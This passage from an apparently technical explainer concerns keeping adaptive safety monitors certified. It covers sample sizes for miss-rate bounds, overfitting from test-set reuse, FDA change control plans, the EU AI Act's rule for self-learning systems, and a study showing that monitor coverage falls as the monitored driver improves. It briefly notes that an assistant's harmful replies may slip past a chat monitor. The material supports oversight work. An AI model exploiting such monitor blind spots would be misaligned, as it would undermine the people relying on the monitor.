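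The owner can certify the monitor only if the interval's upper bound is below the limit. The absence of an alarm isn't enough, because it only means that the lower bound isn't above the limit. With the earlier interval of 1.9% to 4.5% and a limit of 4%, the owner can neither raise an alarm nor certify the monitor without more labels. With a limit of 5%, the owner could certify it.

### Why test cases wear out

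The count of 299 assumes that the owner tests one finished monitor on cases not used to build it. Suppose instead the owner tries 20 adapted versions on the same 299 cases and keeps any that passes. If each has a true miss rate of 1% and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, compared with 5% for a single version. Choosing a threshold or an adaptation setting on the certification set creates the same problem. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, warn that models can easily overfit to a test set when analysts repeatedly reuse it and adjust to the results.

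Training on the test cases is worse still. Drift2Act adds its audit labels to the data it uses for recalibration and retraining, and later audits can draw the same cases again. The bound may still hold for the average error in the current window, but a retrained model may do better on cases it was trained on than on future ones.

Repeated updates need a shared error budget even when nobody cheats, because each one adds its own risk of a wrong certificate. To keep the total risk for 12 monthly updates at 5%, the owner can give each update a risk of 5%/12. Renggli and colleagues show how the cost then depends on who sees the results. Applying their reasoning to the 1% miss rate gives these counts, again with no misses allowed:

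| Use of the test set | Unsafe cases needed |
| --- | --- |
| One update | 299 |
| 12 updates, developers see no results | 546 |
| 12 updates, developers see pass or fail each time | 1,126 |
| 12 updates, new test set each time | 6,552 |

The third count is higher because developers can change the next update in response to each result. Twelve pass-or-fail results can form 2¹², or 4,096, different histories, so the owner divides the 5% by that number. This count holds only if developers learn nothing else. If they see which messages the monitor missed, there are far more possible histories. The system built by Renggli and colleagues prompts for a new test set once it has used up the budget, and the developers can then have the old one.

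These counts may be too cautious for small updates. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues that popular test sets have stayed reliable for longer than worst-case theory suggests because successive models make similar predictions. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) uses the same kind of similarity to design approval tests that need smaller samples.

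If the number of updates has no limit, the owner can give each update a smaller share of the budget than the last. Under the schedule that Lamaakal and colleagues use, the first update gets about 3.0% and the tenth gets 0.03%. Certifying the first would then require 348 unsafe cases without a miss, and certifying the tenth would require 806.

### When the certificate lapses

A certificate applies to one monitor, one threshold, one policy and the traffic from which the owner drew the test cases. Suppose a monitor passes the test with 299 cases and a new kind of scam later grows to 10% of all unsafe messages. If the monitor misses all of these scams, its miss rate is at least 10%. The old test can't reveal this because its sample contains none of the new messages.

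Using only recent cases helps, but detection is still delayed. If the error rate jumps from 5% to 30%, the average over Drift2Act's window of 1,024 inputs doesn't pass 20% until about 615 of them come from after the change. If labels arrive 50 steps late, the owner can't see this until about 665 steps after the change, even by labelling every case. A shorter window would react faster but contain fewer labels, which makes the bound looser.

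A certificate also stops applying once the monitor adapts further. The owner can either freeze the monitor between tests or keep labelling a random sample and update the bound as the monitor changes. A policy change, such as a new ban on betting tips, invalidates the certificate even if the monitor and the traffic stay the same. The owner can still reuse the stored messages by relabelling all of them under the new policy, including those previously labelled safe.

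## How regulators re-approve medical AI that changes after approval

In the United States, a manufacturer must generally apply for approval again before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that retrains its model often could therefore have to apply for every update. To avoid this, it can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and the tests they must pass. The regulator approves the plan together with the device.

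Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued the guidance now in force, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. It keeps the three-part structure of the 2024 version, which is the source of the details and examples below. The guidance is not binding and the plans are optional, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan can face seizure of its devices or an injunction.

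### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the changed device should reach. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific, testable changes. The manufacturer also states how often updates will happen, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether every hospital will get the same updates.

For each change, the modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect new data, retrain the model, test its performance against set pass marks, and release the update to users. If an update fails its tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the failure and not install the update.

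The impact assessment weighs the benefits of each change against its risks, including bias, and explains how the tests control those risks. It also considers how the changes affect one another and what happens if the manufacturer makes all of them.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a safety monitor for intensive care units. It reads signals such as blood pressure and heart rhythm, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms. To pass, an update must significantly lower the false-alarm rate and keep sensitivity (the share of unstable patients the monitor catches) within a fixed margin of the original device's.

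The FDA leaves the numbers blank, but suppose the original catches 90% of cases and the margin is 5 percentage points. An update passes if its sensitivity is above 85% with 95% confidence. An update that catches 180 of 200 test cases passes because the lower bound on its sensitivity is about 86%. An update that catches 45 of 50 has the same measured sensitivity but fails because its lower bound is about 80%.

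The FDA asks manufacturers to compare each update with both the original device and the previous version. This prevents the gradual decline possible in Sandoval and Topcu's repair loop, where each repair was judged against the last accepted one.

These tests require labelled data. The FDA calls the source of the labels the reference standard, meaning the most suitable way to establish each patient's true condition. If clinicians supply the labels, the plan should state how many clinicians there are, their qualifications and how they settle disagreements. The FDA also asks whether any of the labelling is automated, and whether errors in the reference standard tend to coincide with the device's errors. The second question is especially important for an alarm that trains on its own pseudo-labels.

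### Which changes need a new submission

A change needs no new submission if the plan lists it and the manufacturer follows the protocol. The FDA's hypothetical examples show where the limits are:

| Device | Covered by the plan | Needs a new submission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intensive-care alarm | Retraining that lowers false alarms and keeps sensitivity | Predicting instability before it begins |
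| Skin-lesion software | Two more smartphones that meet the camera specifications | Using a thermal camera, or selling a version to patients |
| Ventilator software | Retraining for one group of patients at particular sites | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
| Feeding-tube X-ray software | Higher sensitivity and more types of X-ray machine | Detecting a collapsed lung as well |

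The ventilator example is the most relevant to monitors. The plan covers the retraining, but the manufacturer has changed how it decides which answers are right, so the approved test no longer applies. A manufacturer that replaced clinicians with a language-model judge halfway through a plan would probably have the same problem.

Changes outside the plan fall under the ordinary rules, so a minor change may need only documentation. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) confirm in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the current version still requires new submissions for some changes and includes a flowchart for deciding which.

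The FDA allows automatic updates in principle and will consider plans for them case by case. It suggests that manufacturers limit how far such updates can go and recommends discussing them with the agency before applying. However, none of the six example devices in the 2024 text retrains itself automatically.

Other countries may adopt similar plans. *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published a final document on these plans on 6 August 2026. The document recommends much the same three parts and limits changes to those within the software's original intended use. The forum also warns that differences between countries may complicate a manufacturer's plans.

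### The EU rule for systems that keep learning

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before a high-risk AI system goes on the market. High-risk systems generally include AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body. Under *Article 43*, a system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Under *Recital 128*, these modifications include a new intended purpose, or a change that may affect compliance, such as a new software architecture.

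Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. According to the recital, these changes can include automatic adaptation. The Act accepts automatic updates more explicitly than the FDA's text does, but gives much less detail about how to test them.

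Under the Act's original timetable, these rules would apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying this to as late as 2 August 2028, so manufacturers need to check which date and rules now apply. Europe's separate medical-device law also sets requirements for approving changes.

### An alarm that adapts to each hospital

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell an intensive-care alarm that updates itself every night on the hospital's unlabelled patient recordings. These updates could help because sensors and patients differ between hospitals. But they could also make the alarm miss more unstable patients, and no one could tell from the number of alarms alone.

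Under the FDA's approach, the manufacturer would have to describe the updates as automatic and local, explain why hospitals need different versions, and set limits on the changes. The manufacturer could adapt the alarm without labels but would need labelled patients to test it. The guidance doesn't settle whether each night's version at each hospital counts as a separate modification that needs its own test, or whether testing the adaptation procedure once is enough.

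Testing every version would make nightly updates impractical. If a hospital has ten suitable cases of instability a month, collecting 200 for a test takes 20 months. The manufacturer could instead let the alarm adapt in the background and install a new version only when enough labelled cases have accumulated to test it.

Testing the procedure is more practical. The manufacturer could run the same adaptation on past recordings from 30 hospitals and check the results against clinicians' labels. If the hospitals were a random sample and the alarm stayed within its limits at all 30, the manufacturer could be 95% confident only that it would fail at no more than 9.5% of hospitals. The test would also provide little evidence about a hospital that later changed its equipment or treatment.

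The FDA recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the training data. That is sensible for a device meant to work everywhere, but testing an alarm at other hospitals can't show that it works at the one it was adapted to. A better test would use patients from that hospital who weren't in the training data, and the manufacturer would probably have to justify this choice in its plan.

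Local labels can also be misleading. If an alarm correctly warns of falling blood pressure and a nurse treats the patient in time, the record may show no crisis, and labels based only on outcomes would count the alarm as false. Clinicians could avoid some of these errors by reviewing the signals from before the treatment, without knowing whether the alarm went off.

In the EU, the manufacturer would have to describe the planned adaptation and how the alarm will stay compliant. The AI Act requires testing on representative data against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and monitoring of performance after release. If a system keeps learning, its provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later operation, as can happen when a model trains itself on bad pseudo-labels. The initial assessment would need labelled patient data to measure sensitivity, but Article 43(4)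 doesn't require a new labelled test after each automatic update.

It is also unclear what counts as fixing a change "and its performance" in advance. A manufacturer could argue that specifying the adaptation method and a minimum sensitivity is enough. A stricter assessor could reply that the change is not fixed, because nobody can know beforehand what the method will learn from a new hospital's unlabelled data. The manufacturer's case would be much stronger if the alarm could install only versions that pass a labelled test, because the minimum sensitivity would then be enforced rather than only predicted.

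### When the monitored system changes

Both sets of rules focus on changes to the device itself. An unchanged monitor can also become less effective when the system it watches improves. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli studied this in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022), using simulated self-driving cars in which a neural network drives and a separate monitor brakes to prevent crashes.

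They define the monitor's coverage as the share of the driver's would-be crashes that it prevents. The car's crash rate is then

crash rate = driver's crash rate without the monitor × (1 − coverage)

It is tempting to measure coverage once and reuse it after every update to the driver. But coverage is an average over different kinds of hazard, and an update can change the mix. In the invented example below, the monitor prevents 95% of crashes from easy hazards, such as a stopped car ahead, and 20% from hard ones, such as a cyclist approaching from the side. The counts are for 10 million kilometres:

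| Driver | Easy hazards | Hard hazards | Crashes prevented | Coverage | Crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before update | 900 | 100 | 875 | 87.5% | 125 |
| After update | 100 | 200 | 135 | 45% | 165 |

The new driver causes 70% fewer hazards, but the car crashes more often. A prediction based on the old coverage would have been about 38 crashes instead of the actual 165. Lower coverage isn't always a sign of harm. If hard hazards had stayed at 100, coverage would still have fallen to 57.5%, but the car would have crashed only 85 times.

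Terrosi and colleagues tested five versions of a driver, saved at different stages of training, with the same monitor. The monitor used laser measurements and no machine learning. Each version drove 600 simulated trips in each of four traffic conditions. The table compares the second version with the fifth:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
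| Ordinary | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

In all four conditions, the later driver was safer on its own, but the car with the monitor was less safe. That car crashed an average of 0.174 times per kilometre across the conditions, while reusing the earlier coverage would have predicted 0.107.

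The increase in ordinary traffic is small enough to be noise, and the results come from a single training run. The simulated cars were also extremely unsafe, so the figures don't apply to real ones. The simulation left out crashes that the monitor might cause by braking unnecessarily. Terrosi and colleagues present the experiment as proof that the effect can happen, not that it is common. They conclude that engineers need to test the driver and monitor together after every change to the driver.

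The same reasoning applies to a chat monitor. If a developer trains an assistant to refuse obvious requests for help with fraud, the harmful replies that remain may be subtler and harder for the monitor to catch. If so, the monitor's miss rate rises even though nobody has changed the monitor, its threshold or the policy.

Suppose a hospital installs new treatment software that prevents most of the sudden drops in blood pressure that the alarm used to catch. The alarm may often miss the kinds of instability that remain. Its manufacturer hasn't modified the device, so it may have nothing to submit to the FDA, although the agency expects manufacturers to monitor performance over time. The EU recital refers to any change that may affect a system's compliance, but its examples are changes to the system's own software and purpose, and it doesn't specify whether a change to another company's product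 counts. To find out whether the alarm still works, the hospital or the manufacturer would have to label data from patients treated after the new software was installed.
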